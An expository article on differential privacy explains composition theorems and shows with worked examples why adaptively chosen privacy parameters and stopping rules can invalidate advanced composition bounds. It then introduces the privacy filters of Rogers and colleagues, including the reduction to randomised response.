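# Privacy filters and privacy odometers: differential privacy when the parameters are chosen along the way

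## How privacy losses add up when everything is fixed in advance

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what the statistics reveal about any one of them. A system that meets the standard adds enough random noise to its answers that a reader cannot tell with much confidence whether a particular person's data was included. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed the definition in 2006. The US Census Bureau, Google and Apple have since used some version of it.

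Even a noisy answer reveals a little information, and these small losses of privacy add up. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who pays for staff health insurance and therefore sees how many employees currently receive cancer treatment. If the number goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer has learned that person's diagnosis from two counts that each seemed to reveal nothing about any individual. Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss of a series of analyses, given the loss from each one.

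The classical composition theorems assume that the analyst decides, before touching the data, how many analyses to run and how much privacy loss to allow for each. People who explore data rarely work like that. For them, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) proposed two tools in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. A privacy filter halts the analyses before their total privacy loss exceeds a preset budget. A privacy odometer keeps a running bound on the total loss and needs no budget. Both build on the rules for adding up privacy losses when the analyses are fixed in advance.

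### Neighbouring datasets and privacy loss

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the 2006 paper, instead defines neighbouring datasets as those where one contains an extra person. Switching conventions changes ε by at most a factor of 2, because altering a record is the same as removing one and adding another.

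A mechanism M is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and returns an output. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, the guarantee is usually called pure, or ε-, differential privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make no outcome more than about 10.5% more likely. This limits what people can learn from Alice's participation, but they can still learn general facts about the world and apply them to her. In an example from Dwork and her co-authors, a private study shows that smoking and lung disease are correlated, and a reader who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at risk. The reader would have concluded the same if Alice had stayed out of the study.

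Most of the theory works with a single quantity, the privacy loss. For an output y it is

L(y) = ln( P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y] ),

with probability densities in place of probabilities when the output is continuous. A positive loss means that y points towards x, a negative loss means that it points towards x′, and the size measures how strongly. Pure ε-differential privacy says that L(y) lies between −ε and +ε for every output, without exception.

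A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The converse holds only in a weaker form. Rogers and colleagues cite a lemma showing that (ε, δ)-differential privacy keeps the loss within 2ε, except with probability 2δ/(ε·e^ε). The definition doesn't limit how large the loss can be when it exceeds the bound, so analysts choose very small values of δ. Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10* of a course on privacy in statistics and machine learning, describes a mechanism called "name and shame" that prints each person's raw record with probability δ and otherwise prints nothing about them. This mechanism satisfies the definition, even though the privacy loss is infinite whenever it prints a record.

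If a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is anything computed from its output without going back to the data. Much of what follows relies on this property, called post-processing. For example, rounding a noisy count, plotting it or throwing away half of the output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

### Two mechanisms

Consider the query "how many people in this dataset have diabetes?" Changing one record changes the answer by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism returns the true count plus a random number z with density (ε/2)·e^(−ε|z|), which peaks sharply at zero and has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 14 people, which matters in a dataset of fifty but is negligible in one of a million.

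To find the loss, take neighbouring datasets with true counts c and c − 1. Dividing the two densities at an output y and taking the logarithm gives

L(y) = ε·( |y − (c − 1)| − |y − c| ).

The two distances differ by at most 1, so the loss is always between −ε and +ε, and the mechanism is ε-differentially private. The loss is +ε when y is at or above c, −ε when y is at or below c − 1, and somewhere in between when y falls between the two counts. When the data are x and ε = 0.1, these cases have probabilities of about 50%, 45.2% and 4.8%.

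In randomised response, the privacy loss is always either +ε or −ε, so its size always equals the maximum that ε-differential privacy allows. The dataset holds one secret bit, which the mechanism reports truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips otherwise. At ε = 0.1, it reports the truth 52.5% of the time. If the bit is 1 in dataset x and 0 in dataset x′, an output of 1 has probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) under x and 1/(1 + e^ε) under x′. The ratio is e^ε, so the loss, which is the logarithm of that ratio, is +ε. For an output of 0, the two probabilities swap and the loss is −ε.

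Randomised response is the worst case for privacy among mechanisms with the same ε. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, showed that for any ε-differentially private mechanism, such as the Laplace mechanism, and any pair of neighbouring datasets, a random procedure can turn the noisy bit from randomised response into an output with exactly the mechanism's distribution. By post-processing, the mechanism can therefore reveal no more about which dataset is the real one than the noisy bit does. For δ > 0, the same result holds with a variant of randomised response that reveals the secret bit with certainty with probability δ. A bound on the total privacy loss from repeated randomised response therefore also applies to any sequence of mechanisms with the same ε and δ.

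### Basic composition: the parameters add

If k mechanisms have parameters (ε_1, δ_1), …, (ε_k, δ_k), then releasing all of their outputs is (Σε_i, Σδ_i)-differentially private. For pure differential privacy, this follows because the probability of a list of independent outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio of the list's probability under x to its probability under x′ is therefore a product of ratios, each at most e^(ε_i), so it is at most e^(Σε_i).

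Under basic composition, 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10. That is almost no guarantee, since it allows one record to make some outcome e^10 (about 22,000) times more likely.

The bound of 10 is correct, and nobody can improve on it without allowing a nonzero δ. The loss over 100 rounds of randomised response reaches 10 when all 100 reports are truthful, which has probability 0.525^100, or roughly 1 in 10^28. Pure differential privacy must bound the loss for every possible outcome, however rare, so the bound has to be 10 even though the loss is almost always far smaller.

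### Advanced composition: why the square root appears

Tolerating a small failure probability changes the total a great deal. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved the first advanced composition theorem in 2010, and Kairouz and colleagues sharpened it to the form now in common use. For pure mechanisms with parameters ε_1, …, ε_k and any δ > 0, the whole series is (ε_total, δ)-differentially private with

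ε_total = √( 2 ln(1/δ) · Σ ε_i² ) + Σ ε_i · (e^(ε_i) − 1)/(e^(ε_i) + 1).

If the mechanisms have their own δ_i, those add on to δ as before.

Randomised response shows where both terms come from. Each round raises the total loss by ε if the report is truthful and lowers it by ε if the mechanism flips the bit, so the total is a random walk. Most of its steps cancel, but truthful reports are slightly more common, so it drifts upward. The excess of truthful over flipped reports averages (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) per round, which is close to ε/2 when ε is small. The average loss per round is therefore about ε²/2, which is the drift in the formula's second term. At ε = 0.1, the drift is about 0.005 per query, a twentieth of the 0.1 per query under basic composition.

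The first term allows for the total loss landing above its average by chance. After k steps of size ε, a random walk typically strays from its average by about ε√k, because the variances of independent steps add. By a standard tail bound, the walk ends more than t·ε√k above its average with probability at most e^(−t²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ gives t = √(2 ln(1/δ)), so the first term is ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

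For the 100 queries with δ = 10^−6:

- Σε_i² = 100 × 0.01 = 1, and 2 ln(10^6) ≈ 27.63, so the first term is √27.63 ≈ 5.257.
- The drift is 100 × 0.1 × 0.04996 ≈ 0.500.
- The total is about 5.756, against 10 by basic composition.

The loss exceeds 5.756 only if at least 79 of the 100 reports are truthful, and the expected number is 52.5. The 2010 version of the theorem has a drift term about twice as large and would give 6.31 instead of 5.756.

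Advanced composition is not always the better choice. The table gives both totals for different numbers of queries, with ε = 0.1 throughout and δ = 10^−6 for the advanced total.

| Number of queries | Basic | Advanced | Drift within the advanced figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 3 | 3.03 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.76 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 102.5 | 50.0 |

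For up to 30 queries, basic composition gives the smaller bound on total privacy loss. Beyond that, advanced composition gives the smaller bound, though by 10,000 queries its drift term is nearly as large as its square-root term. While the drift term is small, the number of queries an analyst can ask within a fixed total budget grows with the square of the number basic composition would permit.

The parameters need not be equal, as long as the analyst fixes them beforehand. Twenty queries at ε = 0.2 and twenty more at ε = 0.1 also have squared ε values that sum to 1, and their combined ε is 5.755, almost the same as for the hundred queries. The main term depends on the sum of the squares, so a few queries with large ε can use up as much of the privacy budget as many queries with small ε.

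The figure of 5.756 is higher than necessary because the tail bound overestimates the chance of 79 or more truthful reports. The true chance is about 4 in 100 million, well below one in a million. Kairouz and colleagues derived the exact optimum for equal parameters, which is the smallest ε that holds for every series of mechanisms. For the 100 queries it is about 4.77. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, report savings of 30–40% over the standard advanced bound in numerical comparisons. With unequal parameters, the optimum is very hard to compute in general, though special cases are tractable. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for series of pure mechanisms that use two different values of ε.

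### Four other ways to keep the account

Describing each mechanism's privacy loss by a pair (ε, δ) before adding loses information. Four alternatives describe the privacy loss more fully, add up the losses in that form, and convert the total to (ε, δ) only at the end.

Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, bounds the average of an exponential of the privacy loss L. A mechanism is (α, ε)-RDP, for an order α greater than 1, if the average of e^((α−1)L) is at most e^((α−1)ε) for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The ε values of successive mechanisms add up when they are all measured at the same order α.

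Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) bounds every order at once with a single number ρ, requiring the average of e^(tL) to be at most e^(t(t+1)ρ) for all t > 0. When mechanisms are composed, their values of ρ add. Steinke shows that an ε-differentially private mechanism is (ε²/2)-zCDP, and that a total of ρ converts back to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Each of the 100 queries then has ρ = 0.005, for a total of 0.5. This converts to ε = 5.757, the same result as advanced composition but with a shorter derivation.

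Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) measures how hard it is to tell from a mechanism's output which of two neighbouring datasets it was run on. A mechanism is μ-GDP if this is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. When mechanisms are combined, the squares of their μ values add, so the total is √(Σμ_i²). A count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 is 0.1-GDP, so a hundred such counts together are 1-GDP. The exact conversion for Gaussian noise then gives ε ≈ 4.89 at δ = 10^−6.

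The privacy loss distribution (PLD) is the full probability distribution of L. When mechanisms run independently, their losses are independent and add, so the distribution of the total loss is the convolution of the separate distributions. For any ε, the smallest valid δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) over this distribution, where L is now the total loss. This average is computed in both directions between x and x′, and the larger value is used. For 100 rounds of randomised response, this calculation gives the optimal 4.77.

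### Choosing the query and choosing the price

The analyst can choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Basic and advanced composition still hold, and so do the addition rules for RDP, zCDP and GDP. For exact accounting with a PLD, the analyst convolves a worst-case distribution for each round, such as that of randomised response, instead of the distribution for the particular query.

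This works even though the losses are no longer independent. Smith explains why using the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole sequence of answers is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The ratio of the sequence's probability under x to its probability under x′ therefore splits into one factor per round. Each factor compares the same mechanism on the two datasets after the same earlier answers, so the analyst's rule for choosing the mechanism cancels out. Whatever the earlier answers were, the next loss still lies between −ε_i and +ε_i, and its average is no larger than the drift for ε_i. The tail bound behind the square root requires only those two facts.

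Rogers and colleagues describe the permitted interaction as a game in which an adversary tries to discover a secret bit b. In each round, the adversary chooses two neighbouring datasets and a mechanism based on everything seen so far, and may pick a new pair of datasets each time. The adversary then receives the mechanism's output on the first dataset if b = 0 or on the second if b = 1. The only restriction is that the mechanism in round i must satisfy (ε_i, δ_i)-differential privacy for parameters fixed before round 1, so a composition theorem for this game is about fixed-parameter composition.

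Choosing the next ε based on earlier answers breaks the restriction. So does using those answers to decide when to stop, since stopping is the same as setting every later ε to zero. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) describes why an analyst would want this freedom. Analysts who discover that one more computation will answer their question would like to use the whole remaining budget on it, while those making little progress would like to use a smaller ε for each query and ask more of them.

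When the parameters are fixed in advance, Σε_i² is a fixed number that the tail bound takes as an input. If the analyst picks ε_i after seeing earlier answers, Σε_i² is random and depends on the same noise whose fluctuations it is supposed to measure. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps asking noisy counting queries until one answer exceeds a threshold. No useful ε can be guaranteed before the run, because there is no limit on how long the program may run. Inserting the parameters actually used into the advanced composition formula afterwards does not always give a valid bound either.

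An analyst who plans 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each and stops after 50 can still claim the 100-query bound of ε = 5.756, because the shortened record is post-processing of the full one. Advanced composition gives 3.97 for exactly 50 queries, but the fixed-parameter theorem does not justify that figure if the analyst used the answers to decide when to stop.

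## What goes wrong when earlier answers decide the budget or the stopping time

Rogers and colleagues contrast the threshold loop above with a program that runs exactly k counting queries. Both programs add Laplace noise with the same ε every time, and each query can depend on the earlier answers. The fixed-parameter theorems cover the program with k queries. The loop instead continues until a noisy answer exceeds a threshold τ, then outputs all the noisy answers.

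The length of the loop depends on the data and on the noise. Suppose ε = 0.1 and every true count is 30 below the threshold. The noise exceeds 30 with probability ½·e^(−3), or about 2.5%, so the loop lasts 40 rounds on average and has an 8% chance of lasting more than 100. If every count is 200 below the threshold, each round has only about a one in a billion chance of ending the loop. A differential privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset, including this one, and for every way of choosing the queries. Whatever total ε the analyst promises beforehand, some dataset will make the loop run long enough to exceed it.

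The small failure probability δ builds up in the same way. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) describes a mechanism that prints a secret bit with small probability p and otherwise prints a blank. A single use is (0, p)-differentially private, but an analyst who repeats it until the bit appears is certain to learn it, however small p is. Checking each round separately doesn't prevent this, because the next release never has more than a probability p of revealing the bit.

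So the threshold loop has no useful *ex ante* guarantee, one the analyst can state before seeing any output. It might still have an *ex post* guarantee, whose value depends on what happened in the run. Suppose the loop stops after 40 rounds. For 40 planned queries at ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a total of 4, and advanced composition gives 3.52 at δ = 10^−6. It isn't obvious that the analyst can claim either figure for this run.

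Differential privacy is defined by comparing probabilities over all possible outcomes, and a finished run is only one outcome, so the definition doesn't settle the question. Feldman and Zrnic (2020) note in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* that even defining privacy takes some care when the parameters are chosen along the way. Rogers and colleagues therefore began by specifying exactly what the analyst can do.

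### The game with adaptive parameters

Their model is the fixed-parameter game from the previous section, except that the adversary also chooses the privacy parameters. In each round i, after seeing all earlier outputs, the adversary picks (ε_i, δ_i), two neighbouring datasets and an (ε_i, δ_i)-differentially private mechanism. It then receives the mechanism's output on the dataset that corresponds to the secret bit b. This game is called fully adaptive composition, and its adversary represents any analyst, careless or malicious. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, call the older setting "partial adaptivity", because the queries can depend on earlier outputs but their privacy parameters cannot.

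At the end, the adversary has a record of all the outputs and any coin tosses used to make choices. The privacy loss of this record is still the sum of the losses from the separate rounds. However, each ε_i is now a function of earlier outputs, so it is random until round i begins. Without a further rule, no constant bounds the sum.

The game doesn't need a move for stopping, because an adversary can stop after round 4 by setting ε_i = δ_i = 0 from round 5 onwards. A mechanism with both parameters at zero must have the same output distribution on both datasets, so its output carries no information about b and its privacy loss is exactly zero. Stopping after four rounds therefore gives the same total loss as continuing with zero parameters. The formal game has a last round k, but Rogers and colleagues suggest imagining k as the number of atoms in the universe.

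### Putting the realised parameters into an old theorem

By the end of a run, the analyst knows every ε_i and δ_i used. Rogers and colleagues describe a "tempting heuristic" of plugging these realised parameters into an existing composition theorem as if they had been fixed in advance. The analyst could report the result as a running bound, or stop once the bound reaches a budget.

Software makes it easy to let earlier answers decide the budget or the stopping time. In *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy*, Lécuyer (2021) points out that libraries for private deep learning track the privacy loss of each training step as it happens. The theorems behind these libraries assumed a fixed schedule, so users themselves had to avoid stopping early or adjusting parameters in response to results.

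The heuristic does work for basic composition. In every round the loss lies between −ε_i and +ε_i, whatever the earlier outputs were, so the total loss cannot exceed the sum of the ε_i actually used. This bound holds with certainty on every possible run, so it holds however the analyst decides when to stop. If the threshold loop ends after 40 rounds at ε = 0.1 each, the analyst can correctly report a loss of at most 4.

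The advanced composition bound, by contrast, can fail in some runs, and the theorem guarantees only that these runs are rare. An analyst whose choices depend on the outputs can make them more common.

### Four rounds or seven

A small example, which does not come from the literature but is simple enough to check by hand, shows the failure. It uses repeated randomised response with a very small ε, such as 0.01, and a true bit of 1. Each report of 1 raises the total loss by ε, and each report of 0 lowers it by ε. Truthful reports are only slightly more common than flipped ones, so the total is nearly as likely to fall as to rise in each round.

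After exactly four rounds, the loss is −4ε, −2ε, 0, 2ε or 4ε. It exceeds 2ε only if all four steps go up, which has probability 1/16. An analyst who planned four rounds can therefore quote a bound of 2ε with a failure probability of 1/16.

After exactly seven rounds, the loss exceeds 3ε only if at least six steps go up. Of the 128 equally likely sequences, one has seven steps up and seven have exactly six, so the probability is again 8/128 = 1/16. An analyst who planned seven rounds can quote 3ε with the same failure probability.

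Now suppose the analyst looks at the first four reports before deciding whether to continue. If all four are 1, the analyst stops and quotes 2ε. Otherwise the analyst runs three more rounds and quotes 3ε. Each figure is the correct bound for a run of that length fixed in advance.

The stopping rule can produce a false claim in two ways. The first four steps can all go up, which happens in 8 of the 128 sequences. Otherwise, the run can continue to round seven and end with at least six steps up. Since the first four steps were not all up, exactly one of them must be down and the last three must be up, which gives 4 more sequences.

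| Plan | Bound quoted | Sequences that break it, out of 128 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop after 4 rounds | 2ε | 8 | 1/16 |
| Always stop after 7 rounds | 3ε | 8 | 1/16 |
| Stop after 4 if all four steps went up, otherwise after 7 | 2ε or 3ε | 12 | 3/32 |

The claim fails 1.5 times as often as it should. With the exact probabilities for ε = 0.01 instead of a fair coin, the three figures are about 6.4%, 6.4% and 9.6%.

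The problem is worst in the short runs, because whenever this analyst stops after four rounds, the loss is 4ε and the quoted bound of 2ε is false. The original failure probability of 1/16 was an average over all sixteen ways that four steps can go, but the analyst stops after four rounds only in the one case where the bound fails. Someone who reads "four rounds, loss at most 2ε, failure probability 1/16" can't tell this.

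The bounds in this example are exact, while the advanced composition formula is looser. For four rounds and δ = 1/16, its square-root term alone is 4.7ε, more than the largest loss four rounds can produce, so the stopping rule cannot push the loss above it. But Rogers and colleagues prove that, for a fixed δ, a bound of this form fails in long enough runs, even against an adversary who only chooses when to stop. A NIPS 2016 reviewer of their paper concluded that the failure of the older theorems in this setting was "not just a technical omission".

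Regehr and colleagues list pure, Rényi, zero-concentrated and Gaussian differential privacy as versions that avoid this problem. In these versions, an analyst can add up the parameters actually used and stop at a preset budget without weakening the privacy guarantee. Exact accounting does not allow this in general.

### Why fixing the plan in advance works

An analyst who commits to four rounds makes a false claim only if the loss after round 4 exceeds 2ε, and one who commits to seven does so only if the loss after round 7 exceeds 3ε. Each event has probability 1/16. The analyst who decides along the way makes a false claim if either event happens. Both happen with probability 1/32, so the probability of a false claim is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/32 = 3/32.

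Commitment removes the problem because the bound no longer depends on the outcomes. In the example, Σε_i² is 4ε² for four rounds and 7ε² for seven. Without commitment, it is 4ε² only in the runs where the loss has just risen four times in a row, which are the runs where a high bound is most needed.

Fixing the parameters in advance still leaves the analyst some freedom. As Feldman and Zrnic explain, the standard theorems only need a parameter for each round that holds for all possible earlier outputs. So the analyst can commit to a maximum number of rounds k and a cap (ε_i, δ_i) for each round, and then stop early or use smaller parameters.

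The proof uses the fixed-parameter game, which allows any mechanism that meets the cap for its round.

- A mechanism with smaller parameters qualifies. If it satisfies the inequality in the definition for some smaller ε and δ, it also satisfies it for ε_i and δ_i, because raising them only makes the right-hand side larger.
- A mechanism that ignores the data also qualifies. If it always prints "no query", its output distribution is the same on every dataset, so it is (0, 0)-differentially private and meets any cap.
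- Stopping after round j is the same as using this "no query" mechanism from round j + 1 to round k.

An analyst who stays under the caps is therefore an adversary in the fixed-parameter game. The composition theorem holds for every such adversary, so the whole interaction satisfies the total guarantee calculated from the caps.

The analyst must report the total for the planned caps, even if the parameters actually used would give a smaller one. Suppose the plan is 100 queries with a cap of ε = 0.1 each. After 20 queries at ε = 0.1, the answers look clear enough, so the analyst uses ε = 0.02 for the other 80. At δ = 10^−6, advanced composition would give a total ε of 2.65 for the parameters used, but the guarantee is still 5.756, the total for the plan.

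Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this principle in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*. They describe a mechanism's privacy by a curve showing how well an attacker can trade false positives against false negatives when guessing which dataset it was run on. If the analyst picks the second mechanism after seeing the first output, composing the first mechanism with the worst case over all permitted second mechanisms gives a bound that holds for every rule the analyst might use to choose, and no better bound does.

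### Which guarantee survives early stopping

Early stopping preserves (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but it can increase the probability that the loss exceeds ε. In the example with four or seven rounds, suppose the analyst commits to seven rounds, stops after four if all four steps went up, and correctly reports the seven-round bound of 3ε. The runs that stop early have a loss of 4ε, which exceeds that bound. As a result, the loss exceeds 3ε with probability 3/32, compared with 1/16 if the analyst always runs all seven rounds.

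This is consistent with the proof, because the δ in the definition of differential privacy also depends on how far the loss exceeds the bound. If the analyst had kept going after four steps up, the loss after three more steps would have been 3ε or less half the time, and 5ε or 7ε the other half. The average excess over 3ε in these runs would then have been 1.25ε, compared with 1ε when the analyst stops at 4ε.

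The average excess over all runs is about 0.125ε with early stopping and 0.141ε for the full seven rounds. For very small ε, this average is approximately the δ that the definition requires for losses in this direction. So early stopping made the bound fail more often but did not increase δ.

An analyst who wants to limit the probability itself can use the advanced composition formula with the committed caps. Its tail bound requires only limits on the size and average of each round's loss, and a skipped round meets both because its loss is zero.

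### What a fixed plan costs

An analyst could make the threshold loop differentially private by limiting it to 100 rounds. With ε = 0.1 per round and δ = 10^−6 overall, the loop is (5.756, 10^−6)-differentially private. If it stops after three rounds, the privacy loss in that run is at most 0.3, because the ε values of the completed rounds can be added after the fact. The guarantee for the program as a whole is still only 5.756. If every count is 30 below the threshold, there is an 8% chance that no answer exceeds the threshold in 100 rounds.

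When the cap on each round's ε is fixed in advance, unused budget is lost. Suppose an analyst plans 100 queries at ε = 0.1, finds after 50 that one more precise query would answer the question, and wants to use all the remaining budget on it. The 50 unused queries account for half of Σε_i², and a single query at ε = 0.707 would use the same amount. If the analyst had planned the 50 small queries and the larger one from the start, advanced composition would have given a total ε of about 5.75, almost the same as for the 100 small queries. But the cap for round 51 is 0.1, so the analyst cannot run the larger query.

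Fixing the privacy parameters in advance is awkward for exploratory work. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, give the example of an analyst who wants to use little of the privacy budget on exploring the data and more on the fine-grained analysis that follows. Under a fixed plan, the analyst has to decide beforehand where exploration ends. Setting a generous cap for every round would let the analyst change course late, but every cap would count in full against the budget, whether or not it turned out to be useful.

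Tran and colleagues describe a similar drawback in machine learning. The standard method for private training adds noise to each update of the model, and the privacy loss from an update depends on the amount of noise and the fraction of the data it uses. Developers often get better models if they can adjust both during training, which a schedule fixed beforehand doesn't allow. Regehr and colleagues point to systems that serve many analysts over long periods, where people keep reassessing how much budget to give each query.

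Someone also has to enforce the caps. Another 2016 reviewer asked whether the analyst or the data holder sets the budget, and what happens if the analyst ignores the advice to stop. The data holder runs the mechanisms, so it can refuse any request that exceeds the cap for that round, but only if it knows each mechanism's true parameters. Haney and colleagues suggest attaching verified parameters to every mechanism, so that the system doesn't have to trust the analyst's claims.

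### Released outputs, not raw data

A separate rule is that parameters and stopping times can depend on outputs already released, but not on the raw data. Whitehouse and colleagues build this into their definitions by making each round's ε and δ functions of the earlier outputs. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) requires the analyst's next request to be independent of the database, given the earlier requests and outputs.

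The chain-rule argument for adaptive queries requires the analyst's choices, given the earlier outputs, to be equally likely under both neighbouring datasets, so that their probabilities cancel. If the analyst has looked at the data, those probabilities can differ, and the choice itself can reveal information about the data.

For example, suppose an analyst uses ε = 0.2 if Alice has diabetes and ε = 0.1 if she doesn't. Anyone who sees the parameter learns Alice's diagnosis, however noisy the answer is. A stopping rule can leak data in the same way. The threshold loop follows the rule because it stops when a *noisy* answer exceeds τ, but it would break the rule if it stopped when the *true* count exceeded τ. If the count is τ + 1 in one dataset and τ in its neighbour, that version stops after the first round on one and continues on the other, so the number of answers alone reveals which of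 the two datasets was used.

Caps don't prevent the privacy loss from using the raw data to decide whether to run a query or print "no query". That decision is itself a computation on private data, and without noise it has no finite ε. A stopping rule can use private data only if the rule is itself differentially private. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) gives a composition theorem for this case. Its algorithm splits the data into a training set and a validation set, and the rule that checks the validation set to decide when to stop must satisfy RDP with its own privacy parameter.

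## The first privacy filters: stopping before a set budget is exceeded

With a privacy filter, the analyst can divide one total budget among queries along the way, instead of fixing a separate cap for each query in advance.

### The 2016 definition

Rogers and colleagues define a filter as a function that takes the parameters (ε_1, δ_1), …, (ε_k, δ_k) of a run and returns either CONT, for "continue", or HALT. The budget (ε_g, δ_g) is a constant set before the first query, where g stands for "global". The filter is valid if, for every adversary in the game with adaptive parameters, the following bad event has probability at most δ_g:

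|L| > ε_g and the filter returns CONT,

where L is the total privacy loss of the run. A filter that always returns HALT is valid but useless, so the aim is to find valid filters that allow as many queries as possible.

The filter uses only the budget and the parameters, not the data. The analyst chose those parameters based on earlier outputs, so a decision to halt reveals nothing beyond what those outputs already contain.

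### Checking each query before running it

The definition describes a finished run, but the data holder needs a decision in every round. Each round has three steps:

1. The analyst proposes a mechanism with parameters (ε_i, δ_i).
2. The data holder evaluates the filter on the parameters of all earlier queries, followed by those of the proposed query and then zeros for every later round.
3. If the filter returns CONT, the data holder runs the mechanism and releases the output. If it returns HALT, the mechanism does not run and the interaction ends.

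The check has to include the proposed query's own parameters. Suppose the budget is ε_g = 1, earlier queries have used 0.9, and the analyst asks for a query at ε = 5. A check that counted only the earlier queries would allow this one, and a released output cannot be taken back.

These checks protect the whole interaction because any analyst who works under the filter can be compared with an adversary who makes the same choices until the filter would return HALT, and sets every parameter to zero from then on. Apart from these zeros, the adversary's complete list of parameters is the last list that the filter accepted, so the filter returns CONT on it. The bad event for this adversary is therefore |L| > ε_g, and a valid filter limits its probability to δ_g. The zero rounds add no privacy loss, so the same limit holds for the analyst. This limit implies (ε_g, δ_g)-differential privacy, which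 the data holder can promise before the first query.

Haney and colleagues note that the data holder can refuse the query and let the analyst propose another instead of halting permanently. In the example above, the analyst could still request a query at ε = 0.1.

### Simple addition is a valid filter

The simplest filter adds up the parameters. It returns HALT if Σε_i > ε_g or Σδ_i > δ_g, and CONT otherwise.

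For pure mechanisms, where every δ_i is zero, each round's loss is at most ε_i in size, so |L| ≤ Σε_i on every run. The filter returns CONT only when Σε_i ≤ ε_g, so the bad event never happens.

With a budget of 1, an analyst could run four queries at ε = 0.1, then one at 0.5, then another at 0.1, choosing each value after seeing the previous answers. The whole interaction is 1-differentially private, just as if the analyst had planned all six queries in advance. Regehr and colleagues call a filter "free" when adaptive choice doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

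Simple addition wastes privacy budget in long analyses, just as basic composition does, so Rogers and colleagues built a second filter modelled on advanced composition. Their proof first reduces the problem to randomised response and removes the δ_i, then bounds a random walk whose step sizes the analyst chooses along the way.

### Reducing every mechanism to randomised response

The reduction uses the result of Kairouz and colleagues that processed randomised response can imitate any differentially private mechanism on a given pair of neighbouring datasets. For δ > 0, *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* defines the version of randomised response needed, which has four possible outputs for a secret bit b:

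| Output | Probability if b = 0 | Probability if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly 0" | δ | 0 |
| "Probably 0" | (1 − δ)·e^ε/(1 + e^ε) | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) |
| "Probably 1" | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) | (1 − δ)·e^ε/(1 + e^ε) |
| "Certainly 1" | 0 | δ |

Rogers and colleagues apply this one round at a time. By the start of round i, the earlier outputs have determined the mechanism, its parameters and the two datasets. Only the noise is still undetermined, so the result for a single mechanism applies. The proof replaces the mechanism with randomised response at (ε_i, δ_i) and processes the response into an output with the same distribution as the original mechanism's. The analyst sees this output, can't tell the difference and makes the same choices as before. A filter that works for randomised response with adaptively chosen parameters therefore works for every other mechanism.

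### Setting the δ_i aside

The two "certainly" outputs have infinite privacy loss, so the proof has to treat them separately. It uses a coupling, which generates two random processes from the same random draws so that they differ as rarely as possible.

Each round can draw a noisy bit from pure randomised response with parameter ε_i and then, with probability δ_i, replace it with the output that reveals b for certain. This gives exactly the probabilities in the table. In a run with no replacements, the factor 1 − δ_i cancels from every probability ratio, so the privacy loss is the same as for pure randomised response.

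The remaining step is to bound the probability of a replacement. The filter halts before Σδ_i exceeds a cap, so the expected sum of the δ_i over the rounds that ran is also at most the cap. That expected sum equals the expected number of replacements, which is at least as large as the probability that any replacement occurs. The cap therefore bounds this probability too. This bound holds even if the analyst chooses each δ_i adaptively, because δ_i is fixed before the random draw that uses it.

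For simple addition, the cap is all of δ_g because there is no other source of failure. The advanced filter reserves half of δ_g for replacements and the other half for the chance of an unusually large total loss.

However, the analyst sees only the processed outputs of the randomised response, and processing can merge a "certainly" output with a "probably" one. In an example from Whitehouse and colleagues, a mechanism prints 1 for both "certainly 1" and "probably 1", and prints 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6, it is (ε, δ)-differentially private. But if b = 1, it prints 1 about 52.5% of the time, and the loss is then about 0.1000019, just above ε.

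A simple-addition filter with budget (0.1, 10^−6) would allow this mechanism, and the loss would exceed the budget more than half the time. Simple addition therefore does not satisfy the 2016 definition, read literally, when the δ_i are not zero, but the differential privacy guarantee still holds. Whitehouse and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind by imagining that the data holder also publishes the randomised response outputs. For that longer record, the loss exceeds the budget with probability at most δ_g, so publishing it would be (ε_g, δ_g)-differentially private. Deleting the extra outputs is post-processing, which preserves the guarantee.

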